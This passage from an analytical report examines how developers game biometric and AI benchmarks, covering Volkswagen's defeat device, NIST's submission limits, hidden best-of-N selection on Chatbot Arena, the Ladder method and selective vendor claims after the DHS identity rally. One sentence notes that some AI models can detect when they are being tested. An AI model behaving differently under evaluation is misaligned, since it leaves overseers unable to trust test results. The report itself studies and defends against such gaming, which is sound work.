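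Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) published the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. The limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.043 grams per kilometre. On the test routes, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. Both met the limit on laboratory rollers. The BMW generally met it on the road as well, except during some hilly driving, so the instruments or traffic were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' results.

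California's air regulator and the EPA then investigated. Volkswagen recalled about 500,000 cars in December 2014 for a software update that it said would solve the problem, but further tests in California showed only limited improvement. The regulators refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained the discrepancy, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to defeat the test. The EPA's first notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

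Comparing the tested version with the one on sale would not have caught this fraud, because customers' cars ran the same software that had passed in the laboratory. Researchers exposed it by changing the test conditions. Some AI models can also detect that they are being tested, even though nobody programmed them to.

Regulators responded by making tests less predictable and checking more cars after sale. A week after its notice, the EPA told manufacturers that it might test any car under any driving conditions that could reasonably occur in normal use. The European Union, which had been preparing road tests before the scandal, required them for new models from September 2017 and for all new cars from September 2019. At first it let cars on the road emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, so a diesel car with a limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre could emit 168.

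Since September 2020, EU countries have also had to check cars already on the market, running at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered the previous year. The European Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. In the United States, Volkswagen agreed to a settlement of up to $14.7 billion in 2016, then pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

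### Tying a test result to a product

The easiest way to connect a tested version to a sold one is to publish checksums of the tested files. Changing one character in a file almost always changes its checksum, so a customer can calculate the checksum of an installed file and compare it with the published one. NIST's fingerprint reports use MD5 checksums. In 2004 researchers showed how to create two different files with the same MD5 checksum, so a dishonest developer could in principle prepare a matching pair. SHA-256, a newer method, has no known weakness of this kind, and NIST's *Participation in MINEX III* already uses it to identify the operating system that developers must use.

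Developers also repackage software for the test, which makes it harder for customers to check whether they have the tested version. ROC's submission included a file of about 10 kilobytes named after MINEX III, which presumably connected NIST's interface to the company's main library of 49 megabytes. A customer could ignore the small file and check the large one. However, NEC's submission to the fingerprint search test had a single 370-megabyte library named after the test, so customers are unlikely to have an identical file even if their product contains the same algorithm. Two customers with identical files can also get different error rates if they set different thresholds.

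A signed statement can cover claims that a checksum cannot verify, such as that the repackaged algorithm is the one on sale. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, uses this approach for products that work with federal identity cards. Under GSA's *FIPS 201 Evaluation Agreement* (2020), the vendor warrants that its product is commercially available, or is a pre-release version that the vendor expects in good faith to become so. This excludes prototypes that the vendor does not intend to release. If the product later fails to meet the requirements and the vendor does not correct it, GSA can remove it from the list of approved products. Federal agencies may use only products that meet the identity card standard, so removal could be costly for the vendor.

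Without such an agreement, buyers have to rely on marketing. Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations* reported a claim by TECH5, a biometrics vendor, that its identification platform used the fingerprint algorithm that had done well in NIST's test. That may be true, but NIST had tested the algorithm, not the platform.

A penalty deters false statements only if the developer thinks it might be caught. Suppose a company would earn $10 million by passing off a prototype as a product, and the fine is $50 million. If the company cared only about money, it would be deterred when the chance of detection exceeded 20%. With a $100 million fine, the threshold would be 10%. Volkswagen cheated for years despite the risk of enormous penalties, so signed statements need independent checks to back them up.

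Testers can check whether a submitted system matches the one on sale by buying a copy through ordinary channels. This would also have avoided the confusion over Llama 4, when Meta entered a different variant on a public leaderboard from the one it released. But software is harder to buy and test than a car. A product may lack the functions that NIST's interface requires, and if the developer helps to add them, it learns about the test. Some software licences forbid customers to publish benchmark results. Suppliers to large agencies may also adapt their products for each contract, so the copy a tester buys may differ from the one a border agency uses.

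All three methods describe a product at one moment, and updates soon make the result outdated. GSA therefore requires vendors to supply every update and patch for testing after approval, and its laboratory keeps the current version running for rechecking. MINEX III is less demanding. Under NIST's *MINEX III Compliance Guidelines*, a submission normally remains compliant only if the developer sent its validation package within the past five years, and a newer version replaces an older one with the same product identifier. Face recognition developers can submit only once every four months, so a company that updates its product monthly could have at most one in four versions tested.

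A tester could reduce the cost by running each update on a small set of secret photographs first. If every template and score matched those of the tested version, a full test would probably be unnecessary. This would adapt NIST's validation step to compare the tested software with a customer's copy. The check could still miss a change that affects only unusual photographs, and different scores would not show whether the update was better or worse.

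Cloud services are the hardest to check. The customer never receives the files, so cannot calculate a checksum, and the developer can replace the software without changing its public name. The developer may also try a new version on only some customers. A tester could buy ordinary access and send the same photographs every week from several accounts to see whether the scores change. But a developer that recognised the photographs could send them to the old version, and even an honest developer might change the service between checks. For important uses, a customer could require the developer to keep the tested version available for a fixed period and give notice before replacing it. The customer would still have to trust the developer to keep that promise between checks.

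## Limiting repeated attempts and tuning to the test

A developer that updates its software several times a year can enter several versions in the same test. Its published error rate may then fall because the software has become better at recognising faces in general, or because the developer has tuned it to the kind of photograph the tester uses, such as well-lit police portraits. One version may also score well by chance, since any finite set of photographs suits some versions more than others.

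Customers benefit from tuning only if their photographs resemble the tester's, and never from luck. A tester can separate the three causes by running the same version on new photographs.

| Why the score improved | New photographs of the same kind | Photographs of another kind |
|---|---|---|
| The software recognises faces better | The gain remains | Most of the gain remains |
| The developer tuned it to this kind of photograph | The gain remains | The gain shrinks or disappears |
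| The score was lucky | The gain disappears | The gain disappears |

A developer that receives many scores on the same set of photographs can also fit its software to the peculiarities of that set. The resulting gain disappears on new photographs, as a gain from luck does.

### NIST's limits on tuning

NIST's main defence is to withhold its photographs. It also keeps each algorithm's trained model, data files and libraries fixed throughout the test, according to NIST (2019).

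The third defence is a limit on how often a developer may submit. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that NIST allows only one submission every four months to slow developers' tuning to the test data and to save computing time. NIST planned such a limit from the start of continuous testing, with a minimum interval of 120 days, according to Identity Week's *NIST to hold new round of face recognition algorithm evaluation*. The four-month rule was still on NIST's website in April 2025. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026) gives the interval as three months, which may be a mistake or a recent change, since NIST reserves the right to change the limit at any time.

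The rule spaces attempts out but does not cap their number. Neurotechnology's entry in the October 2026 results had the sequence number 021. If NIST numbered the company's entries consecutively from 000, this was its 22nd version. By contrast, NIST's fingerprint test, MINEX III, limits each organisation to two compliant template generators, according to NIST's *roc+0007 MINEX III* (2026). The count includes subsidiaries, acquisitions and mergers, so a company cannot get extra places by entering through a firm it owns. The face recognition test has weaker protection against this. Entrants need a genuine web presence, and NIST may reject a submission whose name does not represent the organisation behind it.

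### What developers can still learn

Developers know what kinds of photograph to expect. Grother and colleagues declined to supply examples, but they noted that passport and visa photographs follow a published standard, and they named public collections that contain police portraits and press photographs. They also said that 40 to 300 pixels would separate the eyes in a police portrait. NIST's interface labels the type of each image, so the software can process a police portrait differently from a wild photograph. This is realistic, because a system at a border gate also receives a known type of picture. But it allows a developer to do well on NIST's image types without doing well on others.

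Developers also learn from published scores. NIST reports error rates for each set of photographs and for particular groups of people and types of image, so a developer can see where its software is weak and work on that before the next submission. This often leads to real improvement. A developer whose software fails on older people may collect more photographs of them, which helps customers too.

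In some tests NIST has given developers feedback between rounds, beyond the published scores. The one-to-many test of 2018 had three phases, beginning in February, June and the autumn, and developers received technical feedback after each of the first two (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, 2018). In a later test of face recognition in video, NIST sent developers report cards on 1 July 2024, the day it opened the window for second submissions (NIST, *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, 2024). *CHEXIA-FACE Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* (Grother and Ngan, 2016), the plan for a test on images of child exploitation, also scheduled interim results between phases. Such feedback helps developers fix bugs and probably speeds up progress, but it also means that later scores come from developers who are no longer new to the test.

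There appears to be no publicly documented case of a developer fitting its software to NIST's withheld photographs, or of NIST penalising a developer for breaking the test's rules. This is only weak evidence that neither has happened. NIST says it "may" disclose a violation, so it could delete an offender's reports without explaining why. Tuning software to a known type of photograph also breaks no rule, and the 2021 participation agreement for the one-to-many track does not mention it.

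### How much a lucky score is worth

Best-of-N selection means trying N versions and reporting only the highest score. The gain from luck alone is easiest to calculate if all N versions are equally good. Let μ be their true score and σ the standard deviation of the noise, meaning the typical amount by which a measured score differs from the true one. Then:

- measured score of version i = μ + σZᵢ, where Zᵢ is a draw from a standard normal distribution
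- best measured score = μ + σ × (the largest of Z₁ to Z_N)
- expected gain = σ × (the expected largest of N standard normal draws)

With two versions, the last term can be worked out by hand. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. The average of Z₁ and Z₂ is zero in expectation, so the expected maximum is half the expected distance. Their difference has a standard deviation of √2, so the expected distance is √2 × √(2/π), or about 1.13, and the expected maximum is about 0.56. For larger N, the expected maximum is the integral of x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) over all x, which is easy to evaluate by computer. Here φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x.

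The calculation so far assumes that the errors are independent, but versions from one developer tend to fail on the same photographs. If the errors have a correlation of r, each one can be split into a shared part and a separate part:

Zᵢ = √r × C + √(1 − r) × Eᵢ

C is the same for every version, and the Eᵢ are independent. Because C raises or lowers all the scores together, the gain from choosing among versions comes only from the Eᵢ. The expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of r = 0.75 halves it. The table shows the gain when the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points.

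| Versions tried | Expected maximum | Gain with independent errors | Gain with a correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| 27 | about 2.0 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 | 11.2 |

The gain grows slowly with the number of attempts. Going from 10 versions to 27 adds less than going from one to two. The amount of noise matters more, and a tester can reduce it by using more data.

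### When choosing the best version is legitimate

Most developers' versions differ in quality, so the highest scorer is likely to be better than average as well as luckier. Suppose true quality varies between versions with a standard deviation of τ, and measurement error has a standard deviation of σ. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), and on average a share τ² / (τ² + σ²) of the winner's lead over the average version is real.

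If τ and σ are both 10 points and the developer tries ten versions, the highest-scoring version is expected to score 1.54 × 14.1, or about 22 points, above the average version. About 11 of those points reflect real quality and 11 are luck. If the developer releases that version, the published score overstates the product's quality by only the 11 or so points of luck. If it releases an average version instead, the score overstates quality by about 22 points, because customers don't get the real improvement.

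A developer can also test several versions on its own photographs and send NIST only the one that scores best. Luck on the developer's photographs does not carry over to NIST's, so the earlier choice does not inflate NIST's score for that version.

### Why luck matters little in NIST's large tests

NIST tests algorithms on so many photographs that chance has little effect on their scores. The miss rates for police portraits in its 2019 report rest on 154,549 searches. If those searches are independent, NEC-2's miss rate of 0.31% has a standard deviation of about 0.014 percentage points. The report includes up to seven algorithms from one developer. The luckiest of seven equally good algorithms would be expected to beat its true miss rate by 1.35 standard deviations, or about 0.02 points, so it would appear to miss 0.29% instead of 0.31%. The tenfold gap between NEC's June and October entries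 is too large to be luck.

The face recognition industry's long-term progress is far too large to be explained by tuning to the test alone. In 2018 NIST exactly repeated a 2013 test in which algorithms searched 1.6 million police portraits. The most accurate algorithm in 2013 failed to put the right person first in 4.1% of searches, compared with 0.23% for the best one in June 2018. Algorithms from at least 28 developers beat the 2013 leader. Grother and colleagues attributed the change to deep convolutional neural networks, a machine learning method that had replaced older techniques. Some tuning to police portraits may have contributed, because both tests used them.

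NIST's publication rules further reduce the role of luck by preventing a developer from entering ten versions and hiding the results of nine. Under the 2021 agreement, NIST publishes all results it obtains, and a developer can withdraw without a record only before NIST receives the software.

Listing each developer's two latest algorithms instead of its best two also helps, because a lucky score drops out after two more submissions. In the month before 25 March 2020, for example, NIST added algorithms from 13 returning developers and dropped older results for seven of them (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2020, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1*). If a developer's versions are equally good, the better of its two listed scores will be 0.56σ above their true level on average, however many versions it has submitted over the years. The best of ten scores would be 1.54σ above it.

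A developer can get round this by not submitting again after a lucky score, but its software then falls down the table as competitors improve. NIST also runs each developer's two latest algorithms on any new set of photographs, and a lucky score is unlikely to be repeated there. In 2019 it replaced its police portraits with a collection that had more reliable identity labels, and error rates for the same software fell substantially as a result.

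In July 2019 NIST's home page began to list the 20 most accurate developers, using the most accurate algorithm from each. This partly restored the advantage of being judged by one's best score. If NIST chose between each developer's two current algorithms, a developer could still gain only as much from luck as taking the better of two results allows. The page also ranked developers by their average position on several kinds of photograph, which made it harder to reach the top through luck or tuning on one kind.

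### Private attempts on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing large language models (the type of AI behind chatbots), shows what can happen without such rules. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. A language model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

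Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data covering 2 million such contests, with 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers tested several unnamed variants at once and did not have to publish every score. In March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on a leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard between January and March, and the researchers saw none from academic laboratories.

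If Meta's 27 variants had been equally good and their errors independent, the best score would have been about two standard deviations too high. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so the actual gain is unknown. Chatbot Arena also did not guarantee that a model on its leaderboard was the one available to the public, and Meta's entry was a different variant from the Llama 4 model it released. Any real advantage of the chosen variant therefore did not help people who downloaded the released one.

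Singh and colleagues simulated private testing with variants whose average rating was 1200. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in a summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. These estimates are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that measured ratings vary with a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second implies about 27. The simulated variants also differed in true quality, so part of the gain would be real if the developer released the highest-rated one. In another simulation, a developer with weaker models overtook a stronger rival by testing several variants while the rival submitted only one.

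Their experiments on the live site are more informative. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they submitted two identical copies of one of its models. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The reported margins of error were about 20 points each way. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the noise had a standard deviation of about 11 points, and chance could easily produce a 17-point gap between identical models. Luck alone can therefore move a model several places. The researchers also submitted two different variants of a larger model, which were rated 1059 and 1097. Two equally good models would differ by that much only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred the higher-rated variant.

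*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by Chatbot Arena's operator LMArena, objected that the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had picked. The objection is correct, as two conflicting estimates show. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's share of votes against an equal opponent from 50% to just under 52%. By the formula above, that implies noise of about five points. The Cohere models' wider margins imply a gain of about 24 points from 50 equally good variants. Both estimates could be correct if the Cohere models received about a fifth as many votes, since noise falls with the square root of the number of votes.

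LMArena also argued that the bias soon disappears because new votes keep arriving. How soon depends on whether the site keeps the old votes. If a model's score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, it will still be about 5.5 points too high after 3,000 more. If the site discards the votes it used to choose the model, the bias disappears immediately, although the new score is noisier at first. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena planned to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after release. New votes correct the score only if they are for the model that users can get.

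The operators also denied favouring large companies. They said they had published their policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as their capacity allowed, and that they had helped Cohere test nine. They thought it was good that the site helps developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues accepted that there are valid reasons for private testing, but wanted every score published and a public limit, such as three variants per developer at a time. These changes would bring Chatbot Arena closer to NIST's rules, but would also make some developers less willing to test unfinished models there.

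### Tuning to the voters' taste

A developer that tests more private variants also receives more of the visitors' requests, which it can use for training. Cohere's share of the requests rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* measured how much Chatbot Arena data helps a model by training versions of it on different mixtures of data, keeping the total amount of training fixed. The version trained on a mixture with 70% Chatbot Arena data won 49.9% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a fixed set of requests resembling those on Chatbot Arena, while the version trained without any won 23.5%. The benefit for other tasks was limited, as one would expect from tuning to a known kind of test.

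LMArena replied that the experiment provides no evidence about human votes, because ArenaHard has only 500 requests and an AI model judges the answers. That claim is too strong, since ArenaHard results correlate closely with Chatbot Arena ratings across models. But a model can learn to score well with an AI judge in ways that people would not reward, so the gain on the live site could well have been smaller.

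### How much hidden selection a ranking can survive

Readers of a leaderboard usually do not know how many variants a developer tried in private. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (September 2026), Yang and Chen get around this by calculating how many hidden attempts a lead could survive.

They first divide one model's lead over another by the lead's standard error. They then assume that every hidden variant is exactly as good as the competitor, the case in which luck is most likely to produce a false lead. Under that assumption, they calculate the probability that the best of k variants would show a lead at least as large as the published one. The claim holds as long as this probability is 5% or less.

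The top model in the older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of models by their answers to fixed questions, led the next by 2.61 standard errors. A single model with no true advantage would have a 0.45% chance of such a lead. If a developer tests k such variants and their leads are independent, the chance that at least one gets such a lead is 1 − (1 − 0.0045)^k. This is below 5% for up to 11 variants but over 11% for 27, the number that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena.

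The lead can survive more attempts if the variants resemble one another. With the moderate correlations that Yang and Chen used as illustrations, it survives 13 to 17 attempts. For it to survive 27, every pair of variants would need a correlation of at least 0.69, or about 0.85 after accounting for uncertainty in the other estimates. Nobody outside the company can check whether the variants are that closely correlated.

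Even a researcher with access to all the variants could easily use the wrong correlation. In one group of models that Yang and Chen trained, the correlation was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions from two tests, but 0.46 for the average of the two test scores. The larger test had 14,042 questions, and the smaller, a set of mathematics problems, had 1,319. The smaller test accounted for 91% of the noise in the average, and the models' errors were much less alike on it than on the larger test. The factor √(1 − r) is 0.32 for a correlation of 0.90 and 0.73 for 0.46, so using the pooled figure would understate the lucky gain by more than half. The correlation for the average rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated the larger test's subjects, instead of its individual questions, as the randomly sampled units.

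Yang and Chen examined 394 leaderboard claims that a model was better than the one directly below it from another developer. For 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even if each developer had tried only one version. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Neighbours in a long ranking are bound to be close, so this does not mean that the first model is no better than the hundredth. But ranking one place higher is not a good reason for a buyer to pay extra for a model. Of the other three claims, only one remained significant after a correction for 27 hidden attempts that holds for any correlation between the attempts' results.

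Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask developers to state how many candidates they had and to provide evidence that they fixed the list before seeing any scores. Their guarantee does not cover a developer that uses each score to design its next version.

### The Ladder, a way to protect a test set

A developer can use repeated scores to raise its result on a test without building a useful model. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers. The developer submits 400 sheets of random guesses and learns the exact score of each. It keeps the sheets that score slightly above 50% and reverses every answer on those that score below 50%, which puts them above 50% too. Each sheet now matches the secret answers slightly more often than chance, so answering each question by majority vote among the 400 sheets raises the score to about 56%. On new questions, the same method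 would be right only half the time.

NIST's submission limit makes this sort of attack impractical, since 400 attempts at three a year would take more than 130 years. A tester that wants to allow frequent attempts can instead reveal less about each one. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a way to do so in *The Ladder* (2015), for machine learning competitions in which entrants submit repeatedly. The tester first chooses a step size, such as 0.1 percentage points, and then treats each submission as follows:

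1. Measure the error rate of the new submission on the secret data.
2. Compare it with the best error rate published so far for that entrant.
3. If the new rate is lower by more than one step, round it to the nearest step and publish it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

In this invented example, an entrant makes six attempts and the step is 0.1 points.

| Attempt | Measured error rate | Published error rate |
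|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.03% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 1.97% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 1.84% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 1.78% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 1.90% | 1.8% |
| 6 | 1.66% | 1.7% |

After the fourth and fifth attempts, the entrant learns only that neither clearly improved on the published score, not that one was slightly better and the other slightly worse. The attack with random guesses relies on such small differences. On the 10,000 questions, the scores of random sheets have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so with a step of two points almost every sheet after the first would get the same reply.

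Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable step size, the published score stays close to the true error rate of the best submission so far, even if the entrant uses every published score to design its next attempt. The possible gap between the two shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of test questions. It grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of attempts, so allowing a thousand attempts instead of ten reduces accuracy only slightly.

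The Ladder would not suit NIST's main results. It gives a developer's best score so far instead of a score for each version, so a buyer could not see that the latest algorithm was worse than the last one. NIST also publishes many error rates for each algorithm, and each one reveals something about the test data. A tester could use the Ladder for feedback between rounds and keep a separate set of photographs for the final scores. The tester would still have to choose photographs that resemble its customers' own, because the Ladder does not stop developers from tuning to a known kind of image.

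## Publishing results: names, aliases and selective claims

Developers that sign the FRVT agreement accept that NIST will publish all their results under their names. They may quote those results in advertising if they include NIST's web address and a statement that NIST does not endorse any product or company. Like the FRVT agreement, NIST's 2025 agreement for fingerprint searches bans anonymous entry.

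Once NIST has received the software, a developer can no longer withdraw without a record, and the only way to stay out of the accuracy tables is to fail the speed check. Failing the check is not much use for hiding a bad score, because the developer doesn't learn the score either.

NIST relaxed its rule on names for its 2016 test on images of child exploitation, because the application was new and difficult. The test had three phases, and until the deadline for the third, a developer could ask NIST to leave its name off its results from the first two. NIST would still publish the error rates. Third-phase results always carried names. Under the timetable in Grother and Ngan, developers would receive their second-phase scores about two months before that deadline, on private score cards that also showed rivals' results without names. A developer that compared badly could therefore have its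 name removed and skip the last phase.

NIST also intended the final report to concentrate on each developer's best algorithm, whereas FRVT lists the latest two. The rules allowed up to six algorithms for one-to-one matching. If all six were equally good, the best score would on average overstate the developer's true performance by about 1.3 standard deviations of noise.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gives every entrant an alias. Developers sign cooperative research agreements, and DHS may publish what it learns without naming them, according to Biometric Update's *DHS remote identity validation demonstration details revealed ahead of first deadline*.

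### The 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally

In 2025 DHS tested software that checks people's identity online, for example when someone opens a bank account by photographing an identity card and taking a selfie. The test, called the Remote Identity Validation Rally, took place at the Maryland Test Facility and had separate tracks for matching the selfie to the card, checking that the card is genuine and checking that the selfie shows a live person. For each measure DHS set a minimum pass mark, which it called the "threshold", and a stricter "goal".

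Sixteen systems entered the selfie track, which used 1,632 volunteers and three models of smartphone. Paravision, an American developer that took part, published the pass marks. To meet the threshold, a system could reject at most 5% of genuine users and accept at most 0.05% of impostors. The limits for the goal were 1% and 0.01%. DHS judged false rejections by each system's worst combination of phone and card. Ten systems met every threshold, and five of these met every goal. Three others rejected more than half of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Some systems had trouble at an early step, cropping the face out of the photographed card.

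The seven document-checking systems did much worse. Only one met the thresholds for both error rates, accepting fakes and rejecting genuine documents. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

The liveness track had 18 entries. Six were "active" systems, which ask the user to do something, and 12 were "passive", which do not. One system of each type met all its thresholds. Most passive systems were good at letting genuine users through, but 11 of the 12 accepted too many attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

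### Who came forward

By the spring of 2026, seven developers had linked themselves to nine of the 41 entries. Shufti, for instance, disclosed its alias, and Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reported three more developers.

| Developer | Track and alias | Genuine cases rejected | Impostors, fakes or attacks accepted | Threshold missed |
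|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Selfie, MTDS 12 | Under 1% | Under 0.01% | None |
| Shufti | Selfie, MTDS 15 | Under 1% | Under 0.01% | None |
| Microblink | Documents, DVS 6 (inferred from its scores) | 3.15% | 0.88% | None |
| Incode | Documents, DVS 5 | 0.6% | 13.79% | Fakes accepted |
| IDEMIA | Active liveness, PAD-A 5 | 4.8% | 3.3% | None |
| Identy | Active liveness, PAD-A 2 | 6% | 0% | Genuine users rejected |
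| Aware | Active liveness, PAD-A 1 | Under 5% | Not announced | Probably attacks accepted |
| Paravision | Passive liveness, PAD-P 9 | Under 0.5% | 1.7% | None |
| Aware | Passive liveness, PAD-P 2 | Under 5% | Not announced | Attacks accepted |

The entry for Aware's active system is a deduction. IDEMIA's was the only active system to meet every threshold, so Aware's must have missed one, though it did well on everything else. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports Aware's announcement that its active system blocked every attack in two of the three classes and its passive system blocked every attack in the third. Both claims can be true even if the systems let too many attacks through overall.

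The developers that named themselves had done better than the rest.

| Track | Named entries that met every threshold | Unnamed entries that met every threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Selfie matching | 2 of 2 | 8 of 14 |
| Documents | 1 of 2 | 0 of 5 |
| Liveness | 2 of 5 | 0 of 13 |
| All | 5 of 9 (56%) | 8 of 32 (25%) |

Of these 41 systems, 13 (32%) were adequate, but someone who followed only the announcements would think that more than half were. The gap is widest for selfie matching, where both named systems met every goal but only three of the 14 others did.

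Developers that did not announce their results had not necessarily failed. Eight unnamed selfie systems met every threshold, and three of them met every goal. Their developers may have had nothing to gain from announcing a result that several rivals shared. One of the eight may belong to IDEMIA, which advertised its selfie result without giving an alias.

Much the same had happened after the 2022 DHS rally, which tested face recognition on small groups of people in an airport-like setting. Biometric Update's *Vendors reveal achievements in DHS biometrics rally* found that Paravision, Vision-Box and Corsight reported good results and gave the aliases of their matching systems (Miami, Grant and Tioga). NEC's American subsidiary claimed top rankings but declined to give its alias. Pangiam described its scores in enough detail for Biometric Update to conclude that it was almost certainly "Mill",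 so detailed claims can undermine the anonymity an alias gives.

### How several developers can each be the "only" one

Paravision headed the announcement of its 2025 selfie result "Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud". Five systems met all the ordinary goals. DHS also measured how often each system accepted an impostor of similar age, sex and race to the person on the card. Using these impostors raised the median system's false match rate about elevenfold. Three systems kept this rate below 0.01%, but two of them missed an ordinary goal, so Paravision's claim is correct. Shufti, which met the ordinary goals, accepted 50 of 250,000 such impostors, or 0.02%.

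Paravision also pointed out that the other four leading systems had between two and almost six times as many false matches as its own. The counts were 26 for Paravision and 60 to 146 for the others, in nearly 8 million comparisons. Even 146 false matches works out to a rate of about 0.002%, a fifth of what the goal allowed, so the difference would matter to few buyers.

IDEMIA Public Security (2026) called itself "the only provider to meet all DHS performance thresholds" for active liveness detection. This is true because Paravision's system, which also met all its thresholds, was passive. A week after publication, IDEMIA revised the wording about liveness but kept its claim of "unmatched spoof resistance", although its system let through 3.3% of attacks and Identy's let through none.

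The same release claimed first place in selfie matching and "leading document authentication performance". Outsiders can't check the first claim without knowing IDEMIA's alias. It and Paravision's claim might both be true, if IDEMIA had the fewest false rejections and Paravision the fewest false matches. The second claim can be checked by elimination. If IDEMIA was one of the seven entrants in the document track, it missed at least one threshold, because all five entrants other than Microblink and Incode did.

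Incode said in a post that it was "one of only two companies to meet multiple DHS S&T performance goals" (S&T is the department's science and technology directorate). This is true of the document track, but the post applied it to the whole rally. Identy met three goals in the liveness track alone, and Paravision and Shufti met every ordinary goal for selfies. Incode did not mention that its system had accepted about one fake document in seven. It said that DHS did not permit it to share detailed results, but Paravision published its own error counts and the pass marks.

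The more measures a test has, the more developers can make a claim of this kind. Suppose there are four pass-or-fail measures and six developers, each of which passes a different pair. Every developer is then the only one to pass its own pair. Six is also the maximum, by a result in combinatorics called Sperner's theorem:

largest number of developers that can each be the "only" one = the number of ways to choose half of the measures (rounded down)

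The maximum rises if each measure has both a threshold and a goal, because a developer can then fail, meet the threshold or meet the goal.

| Measures | Possible "only" claimants, pass or fail | Possible "only" claimants, threshold and goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 19 |
| 5 | 10 | 51 |

DHS judged active liveness systems on four measures, each with a threshold and a goal. Only six systems entered, but up to 19 could each have been the only one to reach some combination of these thresholds and goals. A developer's claim that its system was the "only" one to reach a given combination is therefore weak evidence until the buyer knows which measures the developer left out.

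NIST's rankings offer first places in a similar way. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*, four developers led eight categories in one update of the one-to-many results: CloudWalk led four, SenseTime two, and IDEMIA and NEC one each. If luck had decided each category independently among 50 equally good developers, we would expect 50 × (1 − (49/50)⁸), or about 7.5, different winners. There were only four, partly because good algorithms win repeatedly and partly because several categories use the same kind of photograph.

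There can also be far more than eight first places. NIST (2021) distinguishes investigation, with a threshold of zero, from identification, with a higher one. Ranking eight categories both ways gives 16 first places, and a separate ranking of American developers makes it 32, before counting ties. Paravision's *NIST FRVT 1:N Face Recognition Performance Assessment* advertised first place in the United States in eight of nine categories, and ROC (2025) called its software "the leading American-made solution". Such a ranking is useful to an agency that can buy only from American companies, but it gives little information about accuracy if the best foreign software is well ahead.

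IDEMIA was still advertising "top performance" in the one-to-many test in August 2026 (IDEMIA Public Security (2026)). A buyer can look up IDEMIA's name in NIST's tables and find the categories in which it did less well. NIST requires developers to print a web address that leads to those tables. DHS requires a similar disclaimer about endorsement, but a buyer can't identify a developer's results in DHS's tables if the developer keeps its alias secret.

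### Virginia's minimum score

Selective quotation can have legal effects if a law accepts a single good result. In 2022 Virginia became the first US state to require that NIST evaluate the face recognition its police used, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022). The Virginia General Assembly's *VA SB741* (2022) allowed the state's purchasing division to approve only technology that NIST had evaluated in FRVT.

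The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* also required the algorithm to have demonstrated "an accuracy score of at least 98 percent true positives" on "one or more datasets relevant to the application" in a NIST report. It separately required "minimal performance variations across demographics", without defining "minimal".

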